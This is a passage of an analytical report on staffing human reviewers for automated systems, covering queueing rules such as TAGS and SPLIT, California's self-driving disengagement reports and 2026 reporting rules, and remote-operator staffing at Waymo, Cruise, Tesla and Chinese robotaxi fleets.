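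A team can also keep short and long cases apart without pausing anything. Schroeder and Harchol-Balter's *Evaluation of Task Assignment Policies for Supercomputing Servers* tests this on about 55,000 jobs that ran on a Cray supercomputer in 1997. The jobs were nearly as variable in length as the cases in the wide version of the running example (the variance divided by the squared mean was 43, against 54). In a simulation with two machines, short jobs went to one and long jobs to the other, with equal work for each. At medium and high loads, the average ratio of a job's total time in the system to its running time was a quarter to a third of what it was with a shared queue. Deliberately giving the machines unequal amounts of work cut the ratio by more than another factor of ten. With four machines and a light load, the shared queue did better. A team with plenty of spare capacity gets most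 of the benefit from sharing one queue.

Splitting the wide version in this way would give half the reviewers the longest 2.3% of cases, about 70 a week, and the other half the remaining 2,930. The long cases are again difficult to recognise. Cases could instead be split by kind, as a rough substitute for length, with permission requests going to one queue and broken code to another.

If nobody can tell in advance which cases will be long, the team can sort them with a time limit. Under a rule called TAGS (task assignment by guessing size), every case starts in the queue for short cases and moves to a queue for long ones if it is unfinished at a fixed limit. *Performance and Stability Analysis of the Task Assignment Based on Guessing Size Routing Policy* (Bachmat, Doncel and Sarfati, 2019) analyses the original version, in which the second server restarts the job from scratch. With the wide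 spread and a one-hour limit, restarting would waste 134 hours of review a week and raise the utilisation of 24 reviewers from 77% to 91%. With the narrow spread, it would waste about one hour a week. A good handover note would presumably prevent some of this waste.

### Reserving capacity for the longest cases

All of these rules protect short cases from long ones. *SPLIT* (Li, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf, May 2026) showed that protecting long cases can also help when there are several servers. The aim was to minimise the chance of an extremely long completion time (waiting plus handling) when handling times have a Pareto-like tail. With one server, giving long cases any priority raises this chance, because every minute spent on a long case delays the short ones behind it. With several servers, one can work on a long case while the others keep clearing short ones.

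Their rule, SPLIT, reserves one server for the largest job present and runs it to the end. The other servers work on the jobs with the shortest remaining times. If utilisation is below (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of servers, then for very large t the chance that a job takes longer than t is essentially the chance that it contains more than t of work. No rule can do better, since a job can't finish in less than its own working time. For 24 reviewers the threshold is about 96%, well above the 77% utilisation in the running example.

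The gain comes from using the servers more fully. Under shortest remaining first, small jobs keep interrupting the largest one. When the small jobs run out, the largest runs on one server while the others sit idle. By the researchers' rough calculation for two servers at 40% utilisation, a huge job takes about 1.7 times its own working time to finish. With a server reserved for it, it takes only that working time, so a ten-hour case would finish in ten hours instead of seventeen.

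In a large team the gain might be small. By the exponential calculation, 24 reviewers at 77% utilisation are all busy only about a sixth of the time, so shorter cases would seldom interrupt a long one, even under shortest remaining first. The theorem also concerns the extreme end of the distribution. In a simulation with three servers, 50% utilisation and a tail index of 1.5, SPLIT had a shorter completion time than shortest remaining first at the 99.9th percentile but a longer one at the 99th. With an index of 2, SPLIT's completion time was shorter at both percentiles.

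A variant of SPLIT works when nobody knows job sizes in advance. As in TAGS, jobs start in a common queue and move to the reserved server once they pass a time limit, but they keep the work already done. The shorter the limit, the larger the reserve has to be. With the wide spread and a one-hour limit, the cases that move on still need 323 hours of work a week, enough to occupy eight reviewers. With a single reserved reviewer, the limit would have to be at least about 25 hours.

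### Human reviewers and the assumptions

The one-reviewer formula assumes that cases arrive independently. Kingman's approximation, which Harchol-Balter and Scully describe, drops that assumption by adding a term for how unevenly arrivals are spaced. Bunched arrivals lengthen the wait proportionally more when hard cases contribute little to it. Suppose the gaps between cases are ten times as variable as under independent arrivals, again measured as variance over squared mean. At 80% utilisation, the mean wait rises from 18 minutes to 77 with the narrow spread, but only from 27 hours to 31 with the wide spread, because variation in handling times was already causing nearly all of the delay.

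The approximation still assumes that each gap is independent of the last, and agents can easily break that assumption. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model an AI system whose reliability sometimes drifts, for instance because its inputs have changed. It then makes more errors on the same kinds of task, so a careful organisation escalates more of them just when its reviewers are busiest. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines how to adapt the square-root rule to demand that is more volatile than planners expected. A margin of 5.5 reviewers covers ordinary fluctuations but offers little protection when one fault makes many agents ask for help at once.

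Another assumption, that new cases keep arriving however long the queue gets, makes the predicted waits too long for some agents. An agent that has stopped to wait for an answer can't send another request, so if one reviewer supports ten such agents, a new case can never have more than nine others ahead of it. Harchol-Balter and Scully report that delays in such systems are shorter and depend much less on the variability of job sizes. The result is idle agents more than a growing queue. Agents that move on to other tasks while they wait, or that run in very large numbers, behave more like the standard model.

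Reviewers also respond to the queue, whereas the standard formulas keep their handling times fixed. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best policy under congestion is to check fewer drafts and check them less thoroughly. In one of their examples, when risky drafts become more common, the reviewer's cutoff for checking a draft rises from an 11% chance of error to 33%. A team that behaved like this could report tolerable waits while letting more mistakes through.

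The assumption that fits people worst is that a reviewer can pause a case and resume it without losing time. Shortest remaining first depends on it, and so does SPLIT on all but the reserved server. Even the supercomputers that Schroeder and Harchol-Balter studied ran each job to completion, partly because of the high overhead of swapping a job's data out of memory. A person who returns to a half-finished investigation has to reread the agent's record and recall which explanations they had already ruled out.

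In the worst case, an interrupted reviewer has to start over. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times for Jobs That Must Start Over* proves that if every interruption forces a restart and task lengths have no upper limit, total times have a heavy tail even when task lengths have a light one. With random interruptions averaging one an hour, a ten-minute case would take about 11 minutes on average, but a four-hour case would take about 54 hours. Reviewers keep notes and remember things, so their real losses must be far smaller, but those losses presumably also grow with the length of the case.

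This favours rules that rarely interrupt. Under shortest remaining first, the 24 reviewers in the wide version would have to put a case aside nearly 500 times a week, because about a sixth of new cases would arrive when everyone was busy. A one-hour limit with a separate queue for long cases would need 134 handovers a week, and no case would change hands more than once.

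## California's disengagement reports

Any staffing formula depends on how often agents require a person and how long each case takes. One of the longest public records of how often self-driving cars require a person comes from California, where companies have reported since 2014 how many times people took over from the cars they were testing. The reports contain almost nothing about how long each case took.

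### Who filed and what they recorded

Every company that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads had to file a yearly disengagement report with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, gives the definition that applied until then. A disengagement was a switch-off of the autonomous mode, either because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For cars with nobody at the wheel, it was a switch-off required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

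The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists what companies could leave out of their disengagement reports: simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found nine fields in each entry of the 2023 reports: the company, its permit number, the date, the vehicle identification number, whether the car could operate without a driver, whether a driver was present, who initiated the disengagement, the type of road and a description of the cause. The initiator could be the car's own system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. Companies also reported each car's monthly mileage (*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, 2021), so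 anyone could calculate the number of disengagements per mile.

### Rates from 2014 to 2025

Test cars drove more than 9 million miles in the latest reporting year, from December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, issued a press release, *New CA DMV Numbers*, that quotes the DMV's data for three companies developing or running robotaxis.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
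|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The three mileages add up to 4.7 million. That is close to the total mileage for tests with a driver that year, so the table probably leaves out the 4.2 million miles of driverless tests.

The year before, Nuro drove 210,544 miles with 103 disengagements, or one every 2,044 miles. The change is too large to be due to chance, but the totals don't show its cause. Nuro was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber, and a company that moves to a new vehicle or harder streets may see more disengagements even while its software improves. Zoox's figure is based on only 20 disengagements, so it is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000 miles. The California DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

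Disengagements were far more frequent in the early years. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, counted 5,328 in 1.1 million miles between 2014 and 2017, or one every 210 miles. By 2019 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had one every 13,182 miles, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*. Over the next six years, to 2025, its figure improved by 46%.

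### Broad causes and particular situations

Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, sorted 39,273 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022, into six classes. The largest was "operator takeover" (39%). The others were the environment and other road users (16%) and faults in planning (17%), control (16%), perception (10%), and hardware and software (2%). "Operator takeover" is the least informative class because it identifies who acted but not what went wrong. Test drivers initiated 77% of the disengagements.

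These shares mostly reflect three companies. Toyota, Apple and Mercedes-Benz filed 61% of the entries, while Waymo, which drove the most miles in 2019, filed less than 3%. A company whose drivers take over readily, or that reports every takeover, affects these shares far more than one whose cars rarely need help.

The 2023 reports look even more concentrated. Ward grouped 6,584 entries by their wording, and more than half fell into a single group, in which the car had departed from the behaviour its testers expected. For 1,926 of those entries (29% of the year's total), the explanation was that the car made a wrong prediction and so planned an unsatisfactory path.

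But the 6,584 entries contained only 312 distinct descriptions, because most companies filled in their own templates. The same description could cover a wrong prediction about a cyclist, a reversing lorry or a child running after a ball. In other entries, companies blamed much more specific causes, such as sun glare, small debris in the road and, in one case, "too big rain". Ward also describes an attempt to turn the reports up to 2022 into simulated test scenarios, but many entries had too little detail to reconstruct what had happened.

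A few broad causes account for most disengagements, but nobody can tell from these data whether those causes cover a few situations or thousands of rare ones. Logs of software agents could easily have the same defect. For example, if reviewers choose the reason for an escalation from a menu of six, the log will contain at most six reasons, however many different situations led to escalations.

### Reaction times

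In the first years, some companies also reported how quickly the test driver took over. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015, in which Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. After a system failure, drivers took over in an average of 0.83 seconds at Google (165 cases, standard deviation 0.53 seconds) and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz (487 cases, standard deviation 0.90 seconds). If the times were lognormal, s would be about 0.6 for Google and 0.9 for Mercedes-Benz, a little less than in the narrow version of the running example.

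Those reaction times show no sign of a heavy tail, but they are the wrong measure for a staffing budget. They cover only the time between the car alerting the driver and the driver having control. They leave out how long the person then drove and any time engineers spent finding the fault. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent is the delay before a reviewer opens a case, and even that comparison is loose, because a test driver is already watching and has no queue. By 2023 the entries no longer had a field for reaction time.

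### Koopman's argument and the trend in rates

Koopman used his example of 100 or 100,000 kinds of surprise to argue that variety limits progress, since engineers can only fix the kinds they have seen. The same arithmetic implies a curve. Suppose a car starts with K equally common kinds of surprise and meets one of any kind every D miles. If engineers permanently fix each kind the first time it appears, the share of the original rate that remains after M miles is about

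e^(−M/(K × D))

In practice, some kinds are more common than others. The common ones turn up first, so the rate should fall quickly at the start and then more and more slowly.

Some of the evidence fits. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalysed four companies' disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019. The disengagement rate at Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, fell by 7% a month, or more than 80% over the two years. Pony AI's fell by about 14% a month. Waymo already had the lowest rate of the four, and its decline of 2% a month was too small to distinguish from noise.

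Waymo's progress since then has also been slow for the distance its cars have covered. They drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly, but the disengagement rate in testing fell by only about a third from 2019 to 2025. With those numbers, the formula gives more than 12,000 kinds of surprise. This figure assumes that Waymo learned from every mile and that its cars met no new kinds of surprise as they moved into new places, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate.

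The other two companies fit less well. Zoox had the worst rate of the four in 2017–19, about one disengagement every 1,700 miles, with no visible improvement over its short record. By 2025 its rate had improved 36-fold and was better than Waymo's. Unless Zoox tests in easier conditions, its record shows no sign that a long list of rare surprises makes further progress hard at Waymo's level. Nuro's rate got worse, which can't happen in a model where every fix is permanent and no new problems appear.

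A falling disengagement rate may also have little to do with how well the car drives. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that drivers may come to trust an unchanged system and take over less often, and that a company may alter the threshold at which the car gives up control. Dixit and colleagues found that in months when the cars disengaged themselves more often, drivers also chose to take over more often (a correlation of 0.73), which they attributed to lost trust. Since drivers initiate most disengagements, a change in their habits could shift the total considerably.

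The trend is compatible with Koopman's argument but is a weak test of it. If he is right, requests for help will keep arriving for many years, which would affect staffing plans.

In the reanalysis, Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent events with a smooth trend, and Pony AI's varied about three times as much. Changes in routes or fleet size could explain this. Whatever the cause, a manager who assumed independence when planning staffing would underestimate the workload in busy months.

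### What the entries leave out

Waymo's 174 disengagements would take about 6 hours of work a year if each took 2 minutes, and about 700 hours if each took 4 hours. The entries contain no information that helps to choose between these totals, yet some forecasts of robotaxi staffing start from disengagement rates.

Disengagements are also a poor measure of requests for help. A test driver can steer round a badly parked van in a few seconds, whereas a driverless car might stop and wait for advice. A remote reviewer can also help a car without causing a disengagement, because the car keeps control of its own driving. The exemption for deployment permits makes this worse, because it leaves out commercial robotaxis, the cars that rely on remote reviewers every day.

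Companies also had some freedom over what to report. Official accounts of the old rule differ. The Assembly's briefing limits it to disengagements due to failures or safety, while the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes it as covering any switch-off, including precautionary and routine ones. In 2014–15 Google reported a driver's takeover only when it judged that safety had required it. Google simulated what would have happened without the takeovers and concluded that 13 of the 69 it reported would have ended in a collision. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found disengagements in the companies' crash reports that were missing from their disengagement reports.

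*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends similar records for software agents, with failures counted per task-hour or per tool call instead of per mile, which would allow the same analysis of trends. To estimate reviewer hours as well, an organisation would need to log when each reviewer started and stopped work on a case.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV replaced disengagement reports with a new set of reports. It had concluded that the old ones gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they mixed real failures with voluntary takeovers. The industry had also opposed a plan to expand them. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) specifies who must file each report.

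| Report | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, for cars that need a person ready to take over |
| Immobilised vehicles | None | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. As of early December, the DMV did not appear to have published any of them.

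Under the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), companies testing self-driving cars report each system failure, meaning a malfunction that makes the driver take over. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so the new figures won't be directly comparable with the old ones. Companies give the time, place and cause of each failure, using standard categories for the cause, but not how long it took to resolve.

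The reports on immobilised vehicles are more useful here because they record duration and cover commercial robotaxis. A driverless car is immobilised when it stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Companies use the California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* to report how many minutes the car stood still before a person drove it, what they tried first, and who moved it. They also report whether the car blocked emergency vehicles or stood on rail tracks, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck nearby.

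A stop seems to fall outside the definition if a remote reviewer's advice gets the car moving again, although the form has a code for cars that moved on a remote assistant's command. The data should therefore consist mainly of hard cases. With enough of them, a researcher could estimate how quickly the tail of stoppage times falls off, but calculating the hard cases' share of total stoppage time would also require data on the easy ones.

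The minutes also measure how long the car was stopped, not how long staff worked on the problem. A car might block a lane for 40 minutes while a remote reviewer spends three minutes on it and a field worker spends most of the time driving to the scene. The elapsed time could therefore have a much heavier tail than the labour, as with the software bugs that stayed open for weeks while nobody worked on them. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport authority reported, based on emergency calls, that unplanned stops seemed to last anywhere from minutes to hours.

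The rules also require remote assistants to have training and a driving licence, which may be foreign, and to be able to immobilise a car or bring it to a controlled stop. The California DMV dropped a proposal to license each assistant, reasoning that they don't drive the car and may change jobs often. Remote drivers do need a permit, as well as three years' driving experience and a clean record. The department can now also restrict part of a company's operations (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In November it banned Waymo's cars from state freeways (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

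The rules affect staffing most directly through response times. Since 1 July 2026, a company with driverless cars on the road has had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the car's situation. In the wide version of the running example, about one case in six waits when 24 reviewers share the queue. Getting that below one in a hundred would take about 30 reviewers for the same number and length of cases. A company could avoid most of that cost by putting emergency calls at the front of the queue, if some reviewer is always free or can interrupt their work.

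## Remote-operator staffing in robotaxi fleets

A commercial robotaxi has no test driver to take over when its software gets stuck, so the company keeps remote operators on duty. These reviewers nearly always provide remote assistance, which means they send advice while the software keeps driving the car. Two papers from 2020 used queueing theory to forecast how many operators American traffic would need. Waymo has since disclosed its staffing, and it has many more operators than either forecast implies for a fleet of its size.

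### Two forecasts from 2020

In *Beyond safety drivers* (2020), Hampshire, Bao and colleagues assumed that driverless cars would account for 10% of American driving and would need help once every 11,000 miles, the best rate in California's disengagement reports for 2018. They also assumed that each case would take an operator 10 minutes on average. They concluded that one operator could replace 14,840 human drivers.

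Their main calculation uses the Erlang-B formula, which comes from telephone engineering. It treats a request as lost if it arrives when every operator is busy. If q is the workload and C is the number of operators, the chance of losing a request is

B(C) = (q^C / C!) / (1 + q + q²/2! + … + q^C/C!)

The factorials become unwieldy for large teams, but each value also follows from the one before it, starting from B(0) = 1:

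B(C) = q × B(C − 1) / (C + q × B(C − 1))

A planner adds operators until the chance of missing a request falls below a target, here one in a thousand. With a workload of 2, one operator would miss 67% of requests, two would miss 40% and three would miss 21%. Meeting the target takes eight operators.

In this model, hard cases affect the answer only by raising the mean handling time, which was an assumption. How widely handling times vary doesn't matter, because no request ever waits and so a long case can't delay shorter ones.

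At the busiest hour, the formula gives 103 operators for the New York metropolitan area and 13 for Buffalo. If requests come in clusters, as when a fallen tree stops one car after another, New York needs up to 122. The researchers also modeled cars waiting for an operator. One model limits the average wait, among cars that have to wait, to 20 seconds. New York then needs 108 operators and Buffalo needs 35. When cases take 10 minutes, this limit requires 30 more operators than the workload keeps busy on average, however small the city is.

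Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated how many operators a single national pool would need if all American driving were automated. He assumed that vehicles would request help at Waymo's 2018 disengagement rate, equivalent to once every 397 hours of driving. California's reports don't record how long disengagements last, so he tried three handling times. After allowing for shifts and days off, he calculated that the country would need 4,074 operators if each request took 1 minute, 19,072 if it took 5, and 37,538 if it took 10.

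The number of operators rises almost in proportion to the handling time because a pool this large needs few spare operators. Goodall found that tightening the target failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ increased staffing by only 6.3%. He also tested an emergency that put an extra million cars on the road at the busiest hour, and the average wait for cars in the queue was 8 seconds or less. But each extra car still needed help only once every 397 hours, so the test doesn't cover emergencies that make each car need help more often.

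### Miles per operator

Any comparison between the Hampshire forecast and a real fleet should use only the forecast's driverless miles, because those must be the ones its operators cover. Its staffing table counts all driving, including the 90% that people still do themselves. For New York, it lists 103 operators and 93.5 billion miles a year. If all those miles were driverless, they would keep about 160 operators busy in an average hour, more than the 103 listed. The driverless tenth would keep about 16 busy in an average hour and more at the peak.

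The 52 metropolitan areas in the table have a total of 1,608 operators and 1.1 trillion miles of driving a year, of which 110 billion are driverless. Each operator therefore covers about 68 million driverless miles a year, or 1.3 million a week, which is about as much as 5,100 average Americans drive.

The 14,840 figure is hard to reconcile with this. Hampshire and colleagues got it by dividing 200 million miles a year per operator by the 13,476 miles an average American drives a year. If the 200 million miles are all driverless, 14,840 is about three times what the table supports. If they include everyone's driving, as the table does, one operator replaces only about 1,500 drivers.

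Waymo reported in *Advice, not control*, published on 17 February 2026, that about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any given time. They supported 3,000 cars, which each week drove more than 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides. That comes to about 57,000 miles a week for each operator on duty.

| | Mean handling time | Driverless miles per week for each operator on duty |
|---|---|---|
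| Hampshire and colleagues, 52 metropolitan areas | 10 minutes (assumed) | 1.3 million |
| Goodall, all US driving | 10 minutes (assumed) | 6.5 million |
| Goodall, all US driving | 1 minute (assumed) | 60 million |
| Waymo, February 2026 | "Seconds" | 57,000 |

(Hampshire's figure counts the operators on duty at the busiest hour and Goodall's the average number on duty, so the first two rows differ by less than they seem to.)

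In the table, each Waymo operator covers about a twentieth of the mileage per operator in the more cautious forecast. Goodall also estimated how many operators Uber would have needed in 2018 if its cars worldwide had driven themselves. For about 620 million miles a week, he estimated 72 to 356 operators on the payroll, or 18 to 89 on duty at once. Waymo has a similar number on duty for 4 million miles a week.

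A small team needs proportionally more spare people, but that explains only a little of the gap. With one request per 11,000 miles and 10 minutes for each, Waymo's cars would send about 360 requests a week, which would take 61 hours to handle. On average, a single operator position staffed around the clock would be busy about a third of the time. Even if the busiest hour brought twice the usual number of requests, the Erlang-B formula would give a requirement of five operators, and Waymo has fourteen times as many.

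### Requests and disengagements

An investigation by Senator Edward Markey provides more detail about Waymo's operation. On 3 February 2026 he wrote to seven companies that run or test self-driving vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published their replies in one file, which begins with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

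Waymo explains in its reply that a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed without help. The car keeps driving and making its own decisions while it waits, and in the "vast majority" of cases it resolves the question before an operator answers. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is clean or empty. None of these requests would count as a disengagement in California's reports, even though each may take some of an operator's time.

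Goodall used disengagements only because no better figure existed, and he warned that real cars might request help more often.

Waymo did not disclose how often its cars request help, but its staffing gives some idea. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 staff hours a week. The number of requests they can answer depends on how much of that time they spend answering requests and how long each request takes. The table uses several hypothetical values.

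| Share of on-duty time spent on requests | Operator time per request | Requests per week | Miles between requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 seconds | 1.4 million | 3 |
| 50% | 1 minute | 353,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 15 seconds | 282,000 | 14 |
| 10% | 1 minute | 71,000 | 57 |

Even in the last row, requests are more than 300 times as frequent as disengagements were in Waymo's latest year of testing. If requests were as rare as disengagements and took a minute each, the 70 operators would together have less than four hours of work a week.

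The ratio of 70 operators to 3,000 cars is weak evidence that Waymo's system handles most driving situations without human input, although it probably does. Human Progress, in *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, follows a common reading and takes the ratio as proof. But with 43 cars per operator, each car could still get nearly a minute and a half of an operator's attention every hour, enough for several short answers. The ratio does rule out continuous remote driving, which would take one operator for every moving car.

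The forecasts overestimated how long each request would take and underestimated how often requests would come, so their staffing estimates were off by less than their frequency estimates. They assumed up to 10 minutes per case. If Waymo's operators take 15 seconds, they handle up to 40 times as many requests in the same number of busy hours.

### Staff in reserve

Frequent requests can't account for all 70 operators, because some of them must be waiting for work. Waymo runs four centres: one in Arizona, one in Michigan and two in different cities in the Philippines. If one fails, its requests go to the others, so they need some spare capacity. Waymo also forecasts requests by city and time of day to make sure it has enough operators.

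Waymo's staff don't form a single pool either. An operator must pass a certification test for each type of request, and the system sends each request only to someone certified for it. This loses some of the benefit of a shared queue. With the Erlang-B target of one missed request in a thousand, one group with a workload of 20 would need 35 operators, while four separate groups with a workload of 5 each would need 56 in all.

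Rest breaks increase the number of staff a company must employ to keep the same number on duty. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, operators take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and half an hour for lunch. These breaks total 80 minutes, or 16% of a shift. To keep 70 people on duty around the clock, a company would need about 290 full-time staff working 40 hours a week without breaks, or about 350 if breaks took up 16% of those hours.

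A company can also save on reserve staff by limiting the number of requests. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are, and if they are too busy, it brings in more operators, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. The last option saves on wages but loses fares. An organisation with software agents could similarly let fewer agents start new tasks when its reviewers fall behind.

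The companies can accept some waiting because their vehicles can stop safely. If nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck is meant to pull off the road safely, so a slow answer delays the trip but should not cause a crash. Goodall set a much stricter standard because he treated a missed request as a possible safety failure and based his target on how often airline pilots become incapacitated in flight. Real fleets have more operators than he predicted, even though a missed request should be less dangerous than he assumed.

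### The Event Response Team

Waymo has two tiers of remote operators. Ordinary operators answer short questions, such as how to get around an obstacle. The senior tier, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, talks to police and riders, arranges towing, and gathers photographs, police reports and sensor logs for regulators. Some of these events could easily take an hour, and the paperwork may take longer, so this team probably handles most of Waymo's hard cases.

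Waymo hasn't disclosed the size of the team, but all of its members work in the United States, as do about half of all operators. If about half of the 70 people on duty at any given moment are also in the United States, the team accounts for at most about 35 of them. The true number is probably lower, since the US staff also seem to include ordinary operators.

So the hard cases that Waymo sends to this team take up at most about half of its operators' paid hours. Their share of the hours spent on cases could be higher or lower, depending on which tier spends more time waiting. If 35 team members were busy half the time with one-hour events, they would handle 2,940 a week, or one for every 136 rides. That seems too many for collisions, police encounters and tows, so either the team is much smaller than 35 or its members spend most of their time waiting or on other work.

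A team doing this kind of job would normally be idle most of the time. If serious events kept one person busy on average, Erlang-B would require six on duty to keep the chance of a missed event below one in a thousand. Each would spend about five-sixths of their time waiting. Hard cases would then account for a much larger share of the standby cost than of the working hours, because they are infrequent and can't wait long. California's requirement that companies answer emergency calls within 30 seconds also adds to the need for standby staff.

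Waymo says the average time from a car's request to the operator's answer is "a matter of seconds". An average this short shows that long cases are rare among requests, but not what share of the operators' time they take. If one request in 200 took an hour and the rest took 10 seconds, the average would be 28 seconds, still arguably a matter of seconds, yet the hour-long cases would take 64% of the operators' time. If only one request in 1,000 took an hour, the average would be under 14 seconds and the long cases would take 26%.

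It also measures the wrong interval for the most serious events. After a collision, the car may get its first instruction within seconds, but the operator may then spend an hour on the phone with the police. Waymo presumably has the data to settle the question, since it logs every interaction and judges operators partly by handling time.

Cases that remote operators handle quickly can still cause serious harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote operator. All seven companies had assured the senator that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. The incident suggests that a vehicle can't always recognise bad advice, at least when the advice concerns the facts of the scene. An operator may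 take no longer to give a wrong answer than a right one, so the error would not stand out in a record of handling times.

### Cruise, China and Tesla

Older fleets seem to have needed more people per car. Cruise had 1.5 workers for every robotaxi before it stopped its driverless service in 2023, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026). These workers stepped in to help every 2 to 5 kilometres (the original unit may have been miles).

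Waymo has 70 remote operators on duty at a given moment for 3,000 cars, or about 0.02 per car, while Cruise had 1.5 workers per car. Counting all operators on its payroll, Waymo has about 0.1 per car, and Cruise's figure is still fifteen times as high. Some of that gap could be due to job definitions, because Cruise's figure may also include field staff and others who never gave remote assistance.

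A fleet that needs frequent help can still run with few operators if each case is short. If a car needed help every 3 miles and each case took 15 seconds, one operator could in principle cover 720 miles of driving an hour, or 48 moving cars at an average speed of 15 miles an hour. At 5 minutes per case, the same operator could support only two or three cars.

Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly for safety and partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. They have since relaxed the rule. 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, puts the robotaxi company Pony.ai's fleet at 2,768 cars on 30 September 2026. If every car were in service, the old rule would require about 920 operators on duty, and Waymo's ratio about 65. The article lists a fall in support staff among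 the things to watch when judging whether Pony.ai can keep its lead.

A rule of one operator for every three cars fixes the number of operators regardless of how much help the cars need. A fleet with very few hard cases therefore costs as much to oversee as one of the same size with many, and the ratio can't be used to estimate the workload. Organisations that assign one reviewer to a fixed number of software agents have the same problem.

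Tesla's system differs from the others because its operators can sometimes drive the car. In its reply to Markey, Tesla calls this a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 miles an hour or less and can't drive it faster than 10. The aim is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or Tesla employee to come and drive it. Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, its operators had used it only in training.

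Remote driving of this sort could shorten hard cases a lot. If a field worker needs 40 minutes to reach a stranded car and an operator can move it in three, the company saves most of the labour and the road clears sooner. But the operator can do nothing else during those three minutes, and a bad connection or a mistake can directly cause a crash. Tesla's limits on speed and duration reduce that risk but also leave some stranded cars for the field staff.

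### Whether fleets need fewer operators as they grow

Waymo's fleet has grown by about half since it published its count of remote operators. A recall in November covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo doesn't appear to have published a newer operator count. If it still has 70 operators on duty, each now covers 64 cars instead of 43. If staffing has kept pace with the fleet, about 105 are on duty.

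Which is closer depends on how quickly the need for help is falling. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue, but it gave no figures. If mileage rose by half while requests per mile fell by a third, the number of requests would stay the same, and so would the workload if handling times didn't change.

Handling times might well change, though. Only Motional's reply includes data on the mix of requests. In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions were about unusual stationary obstacles. That share fell to about 6% after the company made its cars better at changing lanes and going round obstacles. If other kinds of request stayed equally common per mile, total requests per mile fell by almost 90%. But the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common as the cars took on harder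 routes.

The obstacle requests were probably among the easier ones, because an operator only had to approve a route around the obstacle. If the remaining requests take longer on average, the workload fell by a smaller percentage than the number of requests did.

Miles are also a better basis than rides for judging the trend. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data, that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. A car can also get stuck on its way to a pickup, so if the empty share of miles rises, operator time per paid ride rises too, even if the software performs just as well on each mile.

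Philip Koopman doubts that remote operators will disappear soon. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he complains that the industry seems to expect them to vanish any month now, as it did a year earlier. He thinks the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The staffing figures fit his forecast so far, because even the best-documented fleet still pays for about 1.8 minutes of on-duty operator time per ride.

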